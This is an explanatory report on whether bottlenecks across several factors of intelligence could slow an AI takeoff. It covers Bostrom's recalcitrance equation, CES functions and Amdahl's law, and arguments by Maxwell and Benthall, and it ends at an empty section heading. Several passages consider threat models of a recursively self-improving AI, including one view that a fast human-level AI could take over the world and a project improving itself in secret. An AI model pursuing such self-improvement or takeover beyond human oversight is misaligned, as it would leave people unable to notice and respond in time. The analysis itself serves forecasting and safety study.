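# Whether bottlenecks across several factors of intelligence can slow AI takeoff

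## Takeoff, recalcitrance and what counts as a factor

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to AI far beyond human ability. Its length matters because people would have to notice and respond to the change while it was happening. Takeoff might be short because an AI system that is good at AI research could help design a system that is even better at it. This feedback might slow down if some part of the process were much harder to speed up than the rest.

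A bottleneck is a factor whose slow improvement limits the gain from improving all the others. In a bakery with one oven, for example, hiring more bakers and buying faster mixers increases sales only until the oven is full all day. Intelligence may have one or more bottlenecks of this kind. It may also be possible to get around them, as a bakery short of oven space can sometimes buy loaves from elsewhere.

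### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Most of the debate starts from an equation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It appears in *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, in this form:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power (O) is the effort applied to making a system more intelligent, whether people or the system itself supply it. Recalcitrance (R) is how much effort one further unit of improvement requires. Intelligence (I) then grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, points out that he gave no units for any of these quantities. The equation is therefore more a way to keep track of them than a law of nature, but it is still useful because it separates the effort applied from the difficulty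 of improving the system.

The effort comes from the AI system, from the project that builds it and from the rest of the world. At first the system contributes very little. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the work of others. Past that point, a gain in intelligence directly adds to the effort that produces the next gain.

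Before the crossover, the feedback can be very weak. Suppose, as *Superintelligence 6* does, that Google makes searching the internet 10% faster and that its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast as it otherwise would. If Google's products also drove its employees' cars and organized their thoughts, and all of them became 10% better at once, the staff might become close to 10% more productive. The strength of the feedback depends on how much of the work the improving tool does. In the search example, the other 99.5% of the working day is a bottleneck because it gets no faster.

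The same notes break Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff into a chain of steps. The most controversial step, according to the notes, is the assumption that a human-level system would either be close to the crossover or grow explosively before reaching it. The notes also include an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thought would not speed up progress much because progress would soon be limited by slower processes.

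### Constant, falling and rising recalcitrance

Suppose for now that intelligence is a single quantity, and that the system is past the crossover and supplies all the effort in proportion to its intelligence, so O = I. Whether growth speeds up or slows down then depends only on how recalcitrance changes as I grows.

If recalcitrance stays constant at k, then dI/dt = I/k. The solution is exponential growth, I(t) = I₀e^(t/k), where I₀ is the starting level. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69k.

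If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that R = k/I, then dI/dt = I²/k. Doubling intelligence doubles the effort and halves the recalcitrance, so intelligence grows four times as fast. The solution, I(t) = I₀/(1 − I₀t/k), reaches infinity at the finite time t = k/I₀. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1.

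Falling recalcitrance alone does not produce this result. If outsiders supply a constant effort c and R = 1/I, growth is only exponential, because dI/dt = cI. Bostrom's worked example starts with this kind of growth, in a system whose intelligence doubles every 18 months under constant outside effort. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals the outsiders', and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and intelligence in the model goes to infinity 18 months after the crossover.

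If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = kI, the extra effort and the extra resistance cancel. Intelligence then grows linearly, at dI/dt = 1/k, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In Benthall's slightly more general version, effort and recalcitrance each have a fixed part and a part that grows with I. The growth rate then approaches a constant, and there is no explosion. He takes the case seriously because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

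Benthall was wrong to write that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discussed diminishing returns for several routes to higher intelligence, and he held that effort might grow fast enough to outpace a moderate rise in recalcitrance. This is mathematically possible. If recalcitrance is R = kIᵃ, where I is intelligence, then dI/dt = I¹⁻ᵃ/k, and for any a between 0 and 1, intelligence grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. With a = 1/2, for instance, it grows as the square of time. Benthall's linear growth corresponds to a = 1, and nobody has measured a for a human-level system.

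In the falling case, the model reaches infinity in finite time. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubted that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to do this; the model breaks down at some point before then. He also criticised the equation for treating improvement as continuous, when real systems improve in rounds: one system does research that produces a successor, which then starts work. Ord called the length of a round the generation time. He proved that, however much each round adds, growth can become infinite in finite time only if generation times shrink quickly towards zero. If generation times have a minimum, growth cannot become infinite in finite time. If each round also multiplies capability by a fixed factor, growth becomes exponential once rounds reach that minimum.

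In Ord's examples, generation times in AI research range from seconds for redesigning the software that surrounds a model and directs its work, to months for improving the long first stage of a model's training, to decades for replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips. He thinks the very short loops cover too little of the whole process to advance it far. A minimum time per round acts much like the baker's oven, and is easy to overlook because neither O nor R contains it explicitly.

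Whether growth counts as "linear" or "exponential" also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the standard rating of players. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord noted that it is unclear which description is better. A forecast of linear growth in intelligence therefore means little unless the forecaster names the scale. However, switching from a measure to its logarithm does not change whether growth reaches infinity in finite time.

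### How fast and how sudden

The shape of a growth curve does not determine how long takeoff lasts. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but its owner will not experience a "wealth explosion", to use an example from a post by Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy. Linear growth can also be fast. Ord considered the case in which AI makes research ten times faster but does not otherwise change the curve. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress, which he regards as dangerous enough.

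Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration alone. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later defined "slow" differently. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) presents both definitions. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If world output doubled in four years and doubled again in the fifth, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

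Christiano's bar for a slow takeoff is lower than it may sound, since even the Industrial Revolution meets it. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, searched estimates of world output going far back into prehistory for doublings that were not preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

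Christiano's definition is meant to capture gradualness, meaning that a smaller acceleration comes before the larger one. Gradualness is different from length, and *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one. World output is also an imperfect measure of gradualness. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows steadily from a tiny base and barely shows in world output until shortly before it dominates the economy. The output figures then jump without any jump in the technology.

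Some forecasters expect takeoff to be short but not sudden. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the arguments about AI risk, separates three questions: whether capabilities will jump when AI reaches human level, whether AI's contribution to AI research will set off an explosion, and how quickly the economy will grow afterwards. By its account, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects both a jump and an explosion, Christiano expects an explosion without a jump, and the economist Robin Hanson expects neither but still foresees an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. So even if bottlenecks rule out an explosion, people could have very little time to react. A later section discusses whether a lagging factor leads to a jump or to Christiano's gradual rise.

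### Abilities, inputs and tasks

So far we have treated intelligence as one number with one recalcitrance, which almost nobody thinks is accurate. Bostrom separately discussed a system's algorithms, the knowledge it can absorb and the hardware it runs on, and judged some of them easier to improve than others. With several factors, it matters a good deal what kind of thing a factor is. Participants in the debate use the word, or an equivalent, in three ways.

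A factor may be an ability within a mind, such as memory. A system might write excellent code but lose track of any project that lasts more than a week.

A factor may be an input to AI research, such as computing power. Researchers, whether human or artificial, need chips to test their ideas, and greater intelligence does not immediately produce more chips. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, by the research organization Forethought, considers inputs of this kind when it distinguishes feedback through software from feedback through chip technology and chip production. It judges that software has the shortest time lags and chip production probably the longest.

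A factor may also be a task within that research, such as finding out why a training run failed. An AI company's work consists of many such tasks, and AI systems may take over some of them years before others.

A bottleneck in one of these senses need not be a bottleneck in another. A system with poor spatial reasoning has a lagging ability, but few research tasks will lag because of it if AI research seldom requires spatial reasoning. Even a weakness in an ability that the research does require may not slow it. A system with poor judgement about which experiments are worth running could perhaps compensate by running more of them if it has plenty of computing power, so the research would need more chips rather than more time. Conversely, a system with no weak abilities can sit idle because it lacks chips. A company might also require a person to approve every large training run, which would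 make approval a slow task even if the system could judge the run itself and the chips were available.

Writers often switch between senses of "factor", as Benthall does. He took prediction to be an essential part of intelligence and listed four things it depends on: how accurately a system computes, how fast it computes, its prior (its beliefs before it sees any evidence) and its data. The first three belong to the mind, whereas data comes from outside. Accuracy cannot exceed perfection, and speed cannot exceed what the hardware allows, so recalcitrance becomes infinite at both limits. He treated the prior as unalterable and left the recalcitrance of data unknown because it depends on the environment. He concluded that a system could not cause an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own algorithms.

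His table does not quite support this. A ceiling limits only a system that is already near it, and Benthall did not estimate how far below perfect accuracy a human-level system would be. A factor that is hard to improve also need not slow a system's progress if more of another factor can substitute for it. The prior, for example, has infinite recalcitrance in his scheme. If the hardest factor to improve always determined the rate of progress, no system with a fixed prior would become better at prediction. Yet such systems do improve, because good data makes up for a poor prior unless the prior excludes the truth altogether.

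Bostrom relied on this kind of replacement when he argued that a system might still gain quickly from more hardware, or from reading what people have already written, even if better algorithms were very hard to find. Kelly's objection depends on the opposite assumption, that no amount of thinking can make up for slow experiments. In economic terms, Bostrom treats the factors as substitutes and Kelly treats them as complements. The next section gives formulas for both cases and those in between.

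The claim to be tested is that, with several factors of differing recalcitrance, takeoff is fast unless at least one factor holds back the rest. "Fast" here means minutes to days, as Bostrom defines it. That is a demanding standard when improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. A weaker version of the claim would require only a takeoff of months or a few years.

Even the weaker version of the claim needs a qualification. If every factor became harder to improve in step with rising intelligence, none would hold back the others, but growth would still be linear, whether fast or slow. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats the absence of a bottleneck as only one condition for a software-driven explosion. It also requires that further gains in intelligence depend on earlier gains rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up, that improvements not become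 steeply harder to find, and that there be no ceiling just above the human level.

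## How several factors combine into one rate of growth

If an AI system's research depends on two factors, and the system improves one a hundredfold while the other stays the same, its research might go fifty times faster, ten times faster or no faster at all, depending on how the two combine. Whether the hardest factor to improve determines how fast research goes therefore depends on how the factors combine, as well as on how hard each one is to improve.

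### Sums, products and fixed proportions

Factors add up when either can replace the other. For example, a company with two data centres has the capacity of both, and if it cannot enlarge one, it can enlarge the other. If one factor stagnates while the other grows, it soon stops mattering because it makes up less and less of the total.

Factors multiply when each raises the value of the other. The useful work a company gets from its computers is roughly the number of chips times the efficiency of the software, so doubling either one doubles the work, however little there is of the other. Economists call a product in which each factor has its own exponent a Cobb-Douglas function, and the exponents act as weights. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fitted such a function to five decades of AI research output and found exponents of 0.2 for computing power and 0.8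 for labour. At these values, doubling computing power raises output by about 15%, while doubling labour raises it by about 74%. The paper treats Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in chips, as the main driver of progress in AI. This is consistent with computing power's small exponent because a factor contributes its weight times its growth rate, so a factor with a small weight can contribute the most if it grows fast enough.

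Factors combine in fixed proportions when one is useless without the other. A bicycle factory with a thousand frames and ten pairs of wheels can make only ten bicycles. Output equals the smallest factor when each is measured by how much output it could support.

A single formula, the CES function, covers all three cases. The letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution. For two factors K and L it reads:

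Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of K, and ρ determines how well one factor can replace the other. The function is a weighted sum at ρ = 1, approaches a product as ρ approaches 0, and approaches fixed proportions as ρ falls towards minus infinity. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If one factor becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, a buyer minimizing costs will use about σ% more of it relative to the other. The factors are complements when σ is below 1, or equivalently when ρ is below 0.

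The table shows what happens to Y when the weights are equal, K stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 100.

| Combination | ρ | σ | Y when L = 100 | Limit of Y as L grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | infinite | 50.5 | none |
| Product | 0 | 1 | 10 | none |
| Mild complements | −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| Stronger complements | −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Fixed proportions | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

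When ρ is below 0, output has a ceiling. As L grows, L^ρ approaches 0 and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this to AI research, with K as computing power, L as the labour of AI researchers and Y as the pace of software progress. The ceiling is then the most that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress on today's chips. With equal weights, this is a factor of 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1, so the estimates of ρ examined in a later section matter a great deal.

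One reason to distrust any such ceiling is that nobody has checked the formula anywhere near it. Forethought points out that economists tend to estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff could change it by many powers of ten. Economists also chose the CES function more for its convenient mathematics than for evidence that production follows exactly this curve. Modellers still use it widely. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a simulation of AI's effects on research and the economy with three CES functions at its core: one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Separate functions are sensible because a shortage of chips might hold up one kind of work much more than another.

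### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have their own formula for bottlenecks, which goes back to Gene Amdahl in 1967. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the time the job now takes, as a fraction of the time it took before. However large s becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p). In the earlier example, Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, so even instant searches would speed up the company by only about 0.5%.

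Amdahl's law is the CES function with ρ = −1. Its inputs are the speed of the unchanged part, K = 1, with weight 1 − p, and the speed of the improved part, L = s, with weight p. The function then becomes [(1 − p) + p/s]^(−1), which is Amdahl's formula. The elasticity of substitution between the two speeds is one half.

The parts of the job do not combine in fixed proportions, even though all of them are needed, because workers can move between them. A programmer whose coding becomes faster spends the time saved on the rest of the job. If coders could do nothing but code, and the other staff were already fully occupied, faster coding would not speed up the job at all.

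METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, models AI researchers who shift their time in this way and whose code output has risen about eightfold. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that if coding and other research work are complements, researchers spend less of their time coding, so coding must have become more than eight times faster per hour to produce eight times the code. The extra code is also worth less, because the other work has not kept up. These two effects nearly cancel, so the researchers' overall gain stays near 2.8-fold for a range of values of σ. This result is specific to an eightfold increase in code, and the choice of σ could matter much more with a different increase.

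The unchanged part of a job also takes a growing share of the time as the rest speeds up. If that part takes 10% of the time at first, it takes 53% once the rest is ten times faster and 92% once the rest is a hundred times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which combines research tasks through a CES function with σ between 0 and 1, likewise finds that lagging tasks account for a growing share of the cost of research, until they determine its overall progress.

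Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people with faster machines often take on a bigger job instead, with more of the work that the machines do well. An AI company could likewise choose research projects that consist mostly of coding, which would raise p and therefore the maximum speed-up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) accepts this for routine work but not for new ideas. In its model of people working with AI agents, the slow fraction is the novel part of a task, which requires human thought and doesn't go faster with more agents. A company that avoided novel work would get more done but discover less. Whether AI research can get around Amdahl's limit in the way Gustafson described therefore depends on how much of the research is routine.

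### A growth condition for several factors

Amdahl's law and the CES function describe a single improvement, but in a takeoff each improvement also adds to the effort that goes into the next one. The condition derived here is original to this report and extends Bostrom's equation from one factor to several.

Let S be the total effort that a system has applied to improving itself so far, and let I be its intelligence, measured by the effort it supplies per unit of time. Then dS/dt = I. Each factor xᵢ receives a fixed share of the effort and has recalcitrance xᵢ^hᵢ. If hᵢ is 0, the factor is always equally hard to improve. If hᵢ is 1, each unit of improvement takes twice as much effort once the factor has doubled.

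Apart from a constant, then, dxᵢ/dS = 1/xᵢ^hᵢ, so xᵢ grows as S^(1/(1+hᵢ)). A factor with h = 0 grows in proportion to total effort, while a factor with h = 1 grows as the square root of total effort, so doubling it takes four times the total effort.

Now suppose that intelligence as a whole grows as S^θ. Apart from a constant again, dS/dt = S^θ, and this equation has three kinds of solution:

- If θ is above 1, growth is explosive, meaning that S and I reach infinity in a finite time.
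- If θ equals 1, growth is exponential.
- If θ is below 1, growth is polynomial, with I growing as t^(θ/(1−θ)).

The exponent θ is the number of times intelligence doubles when total effort doubles. When θ is above 1, each doubling of effort raises intelligence enough that the next doubling of effort takes less time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same threshold, with progress accelerating when doubling cumulative research more than doubles its results. For software alone, the corresponding quantity is r, the returns to software research.

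Combining the factors also requires a scale exponent, λ. If every factor doubles, intelligence rises by a factor of 2^λ. For example, doubling both the number of chips and the efficiency of the software quadruples the work they do, so λ is 2.

The way the factors combine then determines θ:

- For a product, θ is the sum of the terms wᵢ/(1 + hᵢ), where the weights wᵢ add up to λ.
- For complements, θ is λ times the smallest of the terms 1/(1 + hᵢ), because the slowest factor ends up governing the whole.
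- For substitutes, θ is λ times the largest of those terms, because the fastest factor ends up supplying nearly all of the total.

With a single factor and λ = 1, all three rules give θ = 1/(1 + h). This matches Bostrom's exponential case when h = 0 and Benthall's linear case when h = 1.

Under these rules, an explosion can fail to occur even without bottlenecks. If no factor becomes easier to improve as it advances, every term 1/(1 + hᵢ) is at most 1, so θ cannot exceed λ. With λ = 1, there would then be no explosion even if all the factors were perfect substitutes. An explosion therefore requires either that doubling all the factors more than doubles intelligence (λ > 1) or that at least one factor becomes easier to improve as it advances.

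### Three factors, one of them hard to improve

This example has three factors with equal weights and λ = 1.5. Two have constant recalcitrance (h = 0), and the third becomes harder to improve in proportion to its level (h = 1). The terms 1/(1 + h) are therefore 1, 1 and 0.5. The right-hand columns show what happens if the third factor stops improving, as it might if it were a fixed supply of chips.

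| Combination | θ | Growth | θ with the third factor frozen | Growth with the third factor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 | explosive | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | exponential |
| Complements | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | as t³ | 0 | levels off |
| Substitutes | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | explosive | 1.5 | explosive |

The slow factor prevents an explosion only if the factors are complements. If they multiply, it lowers θ from 1.5 to 1.25, which is still enough for an explosion. Freezing the slow factor slows growth to exponential if the factors multiply and stops growth if they are complements. If they are substitutes, freezing it makes no difference in the long run.

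So a lagging factor is neither sufficient nor necessary for a slow takeoff. The product in the table explodes even though it has a lagging factor. When h = 1 for all three factors, none lags, but θ is only 0.75 under every rule.

Two kinds of software progress may be complements of this sort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes efficiency gains, which let the same chips do the work of more automated researchers, from capability gains, which raise the ceiling on what research can achieve. In that model, capability gains add no researchers, and research gets closer to the ceiling only as efficiency improves, so capability gains alone cannot keep progress accelerating.

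A system can respond to a bottleneck by putting more effort into it. Suppose that the three factors combine in fixed proportions, and that the system raises the slowest factor's share of effort from a third to nearly all. In the long run, intelligence then follows the same curve three times as fast, so growth that would have taken three years takes one. But the curve is still t³ and θ is still 0.75, because θ depends on how the difficulty of the slowest factor rises, not on its share of the effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* has a similar result for people who work with AI. Better agents reduce the human effort that a task of a given size requires, but that effort still grows at least in proportion to the size of the task.

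### A model with hardware and software

The condition for products agrees with an older model. In the blog post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Benjamin Hoffman imagined an AI project that can spend its effort on improving its own software or on earning money to buy hardware. Both grow in proportion to the effort spent on them, and they combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, software^α × hardware^β. Hoffman found that growth ends in a singularity if α + β is above 1, is exponential if the sum is exactly 1, and is polynomial if the sum is below 1. Since both factors have h = 0, the rule for products gives the same result, with θ = α + β.

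Hoffman's classification holds only if the product measures the effort the system supplies. When he first introduces software and hardware, he instead sets intelligence equal to the logarithm of their product. Both exponents are then 1 and their sum is 2, but there is no singularity because the system's effort rises only with the logarithm of its resources. Its intelligence grows more and more slowly.

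Hoffman mainly wanted to know whether such a project would work on itself in secret or trade with the rest of the world. The best share of effort to spend on software is α/(α + β), which is half if the exponents are equal. Neither the price of hardware nor a steady fall in that price changes this share. If hardware has a large weight, the project would therefore keep earning money to buy it, and its progress would remain tied to the wider economy.

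A falling hardware price does change how fast intelligence grows, however. Suppose that α and β are both 0.4, so growth would be polynomial at a constant price. If the same effort buys 10% more hardware each year, intelligence grows exponentially under the equations, by about 20% a year. Outside progress in one factor can thus sustain exponential growth that the system could not sustain by itself.

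### Growth before the slow factor takes over

The exponent θ describes the long run, which may be far off when the factors are complements. Until then, θ equals λ times a weighted average of the terms 1/(1 + hᵢ), where each factor's weight is its current share of the sum inside the CES function. These shares stay constant when the factors are multiplied together, but with complements the slowest factor's share rises towards 1 as the others pull ahead of it.

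Suppose all three factors in the example start at the same level. Each then has a share of one third, and θ starts at 1.25 whether the factors are complements or multiply together. If they are complements, θ then falls. The explosive phase ends when the slow factor's share reaches two thirds, which brings θ down to 1. By that point, intelligence has grown about 23-fold if ρ is −1, about 2,400-fold if ρ is −0.4, and about six million-fold if ρ is −0.2. People who agree on which factor is the bottleneck can therefore still expect very different takeoffs if they disagree about ρ.

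*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models two feedback loops through which better algorithms lead to further improvements, one direct and one that works by making AI more capable. Acceleration sustains itself if the total elasticity of the two loops is above 1, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. This total may fall over time as complementary inputs become scarce. The paper considers inputs such as computing power, data, and, if AI can help with only some parts of research, human labour. Measuring a total above 1 early in a takeoff would therefore not guarantee that the acceleration continued.

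Early measurements might not show whether AI labour and computing power are complements or simply multiply. With computing power fixed and the two factors weighted equally, ten times as much labour raises the pace of research 3.2-fold if they multiply and 2.8-fold if ρ is −0.2, a gap that would be hard to detect in real data. With a thousand times as much labour, the increases are 32-fold and 10-fold, and with a hundred thousand times as much, they are 316-fold and 20-fold. At ρ = −0.2 the increase can't exceed 32-fold, and reaching half of that takes about 14,000 times as much labour.

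The answer also depends on what counts as a factor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that an explosion depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which in turn depends on how large the experiments must be. Computing power may remain a bottleneck even after AI has taken over the thinking if progress requires experiments at the scale of the largest models. The bottleneck is weaker if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, because they can run many more of them on the same chips.

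Forethought's more basic objection to the CES function with ρ below 0, which it calls a "weakest link" formula, is that there may be several routes to much more intelligent AI, and only one has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design better large ones, or improve the software that surrounds a model. Progress would then depend more on the strongest route than on the weakest factor.

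The two pictures are compatible because factors can be complements within a route while the routes are substitutes for each other. The overall θ is then that of the route with the highest θ. Suppose one route needs large experiments on a fixed stock of chips, so its θ is 0, and another relies on small experiments and has a θ of 1.2. Growth is explosive as long as the second route remains open. Like any route, it might be exhausted before it yields much progress, and the long-run exponent can't be used to predict when. A shortage of chips would rule out explosive growth only if it held back every route, including those nobody has tried yet.

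## Whether one weak mental ability could hold back the rest

A mathematician who forgot each day's work overnight would prove few theorems, however well she reasoned. An AI system with a similar weakness might be slow to design its successor, even if its other abilities improved quickly. How much the weakness mattered would depend on how mental abilities combine. Writers on takeoff have assumed very different rules for how they do, sometimes within the same essay.

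### Multiplied factors and separate modules

One such essay is John Maxwell's *Why AI may not foom*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong around 2012 in response to a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, explosive takeoff.) In one passage, he suggests that several factors may multiply together to produce intelligence:

intelligence = processing speed × brain volume for abstract thought × neuron density × connections per neuron × tendency to think abstractly × mental algorithms

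Improving all six by 20% would roughly triple intelligence, because 1.2⁶ is about 3. As in any product, no factor can block the others.

Maxwell describes how a programmer improves a piece of code. The programmer chooses a feature, recalls how the relevant code works, compares ways of adding the feature, writes it, tests it and fixes the bugs. If looking through existing code takes 5% of the time, a tool that eliminated that step would make the programmer only about 5% faster, by Amdahl's law. Maxwell applies the same reasoning to a mind that spreads its computation fairly evenly over many different modules. Upgrading one module does little, and a gain of several orders of magnitude requires radical improvement in almost all of them, so a few modules that are hard to improve can prevent it.

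The two passages use different rules for combining the parts of a mind. If a mind has ten equally important parts and nine become a thousand times better, the result depends on the rule. If the parts multiply, with weights that add up to 1, the mind becomes about 500 times better. If each part takes a tenth of the thinking time, as in the programming example, the mind becomes 9.9 times faster, and it can never become more than ten times faster unless the remaining part also improves.

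Both rules could still be right, because they concern different kinds of factors. Processing speed and neuron density are properties of a whole brain, so raising them helps every module at once, whereas each module does only part of the work. Running all of a system's modules on faster chips would therefore remove a bottleneck that improving them one at a time could not.

Taken literally, the product favours an explosion. Doubling all six factors multiplies intelligence by 64, so the scale exponent λ is 6, and θ would be 3 even if every factor became harder to improve in proportion to its level. But Maxwell thought there was a decent chance of exponential or slower growth. That view fits his equation only because he assumed that a properly confined AI could change nothing but its software. With the other five factors fixed, θ is at most 1 unless software becomes easier to improve as it advances.

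He also estimated how slow the growth might be. Suppose that AI research began in 2000 and that in 2080 it produces a system as capable as all the world's AI researchers together. Eighty years of research have gone into the system's software, and the system adds one more year's worth each year. The software's quality therefore improves by 1/80, or 1.25%, in the first year, and at that rate takes more than half a century to double. One commenter pointed out that this result depends entirely on the starting date. If the count began in 2070, the same reasoning would give a doubling time of about seven years.

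Another commenter objected that an AI equal to human researchers on average would be much stronger than they are in some areas, such as arithmetic. Maxwell agreed that a single number was a coarse approximation but thought nothing better was available. An AI with such uneven abilities might do some parts of research almost instantly but still be held up by the parts it does badly.

### Ways round a scarce part

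The most direct reply to the bottleneck argument, in the discussion below Maxwell's essay, compared a mind with an economy. Economies have many dissimilar parts, yet they have doubled in size repeatedly. When an input becomes scarce, its buyers have a reason to use less of it, make it differently or replace it, as people replaced whale oil with mineral oil. Progress elsewhere also leaves more resources to spend on the parts that lag.

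The comparison with economies is better evidence that growth would continue than that it would be fast. Economies have usually taken years or decades to double, partly because finding and building replacements for scarce inputs takes time. Buyers can also learn from prices which input is scarce. Programmers can measure how long each part of a program runs, but nobody has an equally simple way to find out which mental ability is at fault when an AI system chooses a poor experiment.

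Engineers often gain more by replacing a part than by improving it. Compilers are programs that translate code into machine instructions. Maxwell cited an estimate that compiler research between about 1970 and 2001 made typical programs run only 3.3 times faster if they worked mainly with whole numbers and 8.1 times faster if they worked mainly with decimals. He suspected that a compiler, like a general AI, has to handle too many different situations for any one improvement to help much. A commenter replied that such estimates come from recompiling the same old program, and that a modern program written for the same scientific problem should run about a thousand times faster.

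There are also limits to how far one factor can replace another. One commenter argued that a chicken's brain would not become a superhuman intelligence if it ran 10,000 times faster. Maxwell's product implies that it might, because a large enough gain in speed makes up for any shortfall in algorithms. The chicken example suggests that speed and algorithms are complements, at least in a mind that limited. Another participant thought that a human-level AI could be powerful enough to take over the world if it ran ten or a hundred times faster, even if it was no cleverer than a person. Two factors might therefore replace each other badly at one level of ability and well at another. The CES function cannot represent this, because its elasticity of substitution is the same everywhere.

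A bottleneck might also take effect too late to offer any protection. Someone replying to Maxwell pointed out that Amdahl's law would be little comfort if it stopped an AI's progress only after the AI had become superintelligent.

### Prediction as an indispensable ability

Benthall applied the weakest-link idea to a single ability. He argued that getting better at anything, including the design of AI, partly consists in predicting it better. If prediction were very hard to improve, progress in other abilities could not produce an intelligence explosion. He modelled prediction with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after a system has seen data D:

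P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

In his scheme, accuracy and speed have upper limits, the prior P(H) cannot change, and the recalcitrance of data is unknown. The scheme looks much less restrictive when one considers the effect of a shortage of each factor.

Accuracy is how closely a program computes the formula, which many programs only approximate. A program that computes it perfectly cannot become more accurate, but it also doesn't need to. If a tenth of a system's errors came from faulty calculation and the rest from poor data, perfect calculation would remove that tenth, and better data could still remove the others.

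The speed of takeoff depends on how far the AI is from the ceiling. A commenter on Maxwell's essay gave the example of a program that runs at 25% of the best possible efficiency, which can double its efficiency only twice. A program at a millionth of the best possible efficiency could double it about 20 times. Nobody knows which program a human-level AI would more closely resemble. Faster hardware also raises the ceiling, but Benthall left it out because he asked only what a system could do through self-modification.

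A system can often overcome a bad prior with little evidence. Suppose it initially considers the true hypothesis a thousand times less likely than a false one, and each new observation is twice as likely if the true hypothesis holds. Each observation then doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis. After ten observations the two hypotheses are about equally likely, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and after ten more the true one is about a thousand times more likely. If the prior odds had been a million to one against the true hypothesis, 20 observations would have made the two about equally likely.

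Benthall set no upper bound on data but noted that more data does not always help. A system that learns from a biased sample can calculate perfectly and still predict worse than before. Useful data often comes only from interacting with the world, and without a model of the system's surroundings, he could not say how hard that would be. He therefore concluded that controlling hardware and data storage might matter more than controlling the design of algorithms.

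When Benthall presented the paper on LessWrong, the first commenter accused him of confusing the claim that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which almost everyone accepts, with the claim that it will fail to happen near the human level. The stopping point may lie far above that level. Another reader accepted part of this criticism but thought Benthall was right not to treat recalcitrance as constant. This reader observed that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both grow exponentially at first and then level off, but differ enormously in scale.

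A commenter on Benthall's post questioned whether his list was complete. Besides applying Bayes' rule, a reasoner with little memory and few observations has to find good approximations for P(D|H), which requires simple but accurate models of the world. If reasoning were only the repeated use of Bayes' rule, people would differ only in processing speed and access to data. The commenter also argued that systems can learn their priors from experience, and that an AI with internet access would have far more data than it could process in any reasonable time. To rule out an explosion, Benthall would have needed to show that recalcitrance rises at least in proportion to intelligence within the relevant range.

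One participant in that discussion made the opposite assumption from Benthall's. He counted about 30 levels at which an AI could improve itself, from its hardware to its goals, and supposed that each would plateau after a fivefold gain. He multiplied these gains to get a total of more than 10²⁰. If the 30 levels were instead stages of one process, and each became five times faster, the whole process would become only five times faster. The individual gains are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from how they are combined.

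### Ten abilities in AI systems

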